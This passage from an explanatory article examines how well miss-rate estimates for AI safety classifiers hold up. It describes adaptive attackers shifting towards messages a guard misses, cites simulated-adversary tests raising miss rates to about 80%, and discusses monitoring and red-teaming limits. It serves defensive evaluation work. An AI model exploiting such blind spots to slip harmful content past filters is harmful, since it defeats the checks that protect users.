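Σ Q(x) · 1[guard passes x]

where the sum runs over all harmful messages. At the crossing, the weather doesn't depend on the classifier's mistakes. People who want a harmful message to pass can see that the system refused them and send something else. Q therefore depends on the guard, and may shift towards the messages it gets wrong.

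If Q can change freely, the average miss rate on past messages doesn't limit the future miss rate. If the guard passes even one kind of harmful message, the miss rate could in principle reach 100%, because everyone could send that kind. A larger test doesn't solve this. If a guard caught all of 10,000 past harmful messages, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 0.03% for messages drawn in the same way, but the test wouldn't rule out other harmful messages that could pass.

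The true rate will usually lie between the tested rate and this extreme. Suppose that 80 of the 100 harmful messages a day come from people who don't adapt, and the guard misses 5% of those, or 4. The other 20 come from people who do adapt, and it misses 80% of those, or 16. The guard then misses 20 messages a day, four times the 5 expected from the tested rate. Collecting more past messages would make the 5% figure more precise but wouldn't reveal that the guard misses 20 messages a day.

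Reweighting the test results, which worked for winter nights at the crossing, doesn't help here either, because the team would need to know the new Q in advance, and Q depends on what people learn about the guard after its release.

Jawad and colleagues state that their bound doesn't cover adversaries who adapt or a change in the mix of attacks. They also tested several prompts against a simulated adversary. Two prompts from ordinary optimisation methods, which had missed 33% and 37% of attacks in the standard test, eventually missed about 80%. A prompt certified at a 10% miss rate had missed 2% in the standard test and never missed more than 7% against the adversary. They call this test a diagnostic, not a guarantee, since a different adversary might do better.

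Confidence scores may also be unreliable on messages written to get past safety measures. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8 on such messages but an expected calibration error of 34.9%. A rule that sends only low-confidence messages to a reviewer could therefore work well on ordinary traffic but badly on these messages.

Monitoring is harder too. In the example, about one passed message in 200,000 is harmful, so a team that labelled 1,000 random passed messages a day would find a miss about every 200 days. If correct flags fell from 95 a day to 50, people might be sending fewer harmful messages or the guard might be missing more of them. The team needs other evidence, such as checks on the language model's answers, user reports and investigations of accounts with earlier violations.

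Operators can also hire people to try to defeat the guard. A success proves that a weakness exists and gives the developers something to fix. The share of attempts that succeed doesn't estimate the miss rate in use, because the testers' skill, time and aims differ from those of real attackers. If testing finds no weakness, the operator learns only that those testers failed in the time they had.

### What the estimate still supports

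The false flag rate remains meaningful because people with harmless messages have little reason to seek a refusal. The operator can estimate it from a random sample of ordinary traffic and use it to plan reviewers' work. The operator has to repeat the estimate when the traffic changes, for example when the service opens in another language.

The miss rate on past messages still estimates how often the classifier will miss harmful messages from people who don't adapt to it. The operator can also use it to rule out a weak classifier. If a classifier misses 30% of the harmful messages in an existing collection, the operator has no reason to expect better results against people who are trying to defeat it.

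Two versions of a guard can also be compared by running both on the same messages. Only the messages on which they disagree count. Suppose they disagree on 40 of 1,000 harmful messages, and the new version is right on 30 of those. If the versions were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about once in 900 comparisons. This is strong evidence that the new version misses fewer harmful messages of the kind in the test. But if its developers trained it on similar messages, it may have no advantage against new attacks, so the people who try to defeat the guard should test both versions too.

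A safety case can use these results if it limits its claims to the kinds of traffic they cover. In the example, the operator could claim that the guard falsely flags at most 0.6% of ordinary harmless messages and misses at most 6.3% of harmful messages like those collected, each with 95% confidence. To claim that the service is also safe against people who adapt, the operator needs separate evidence about the language model's own refusals, the checks on its answers and how quickly the operator can respond to newly found weaknesses.
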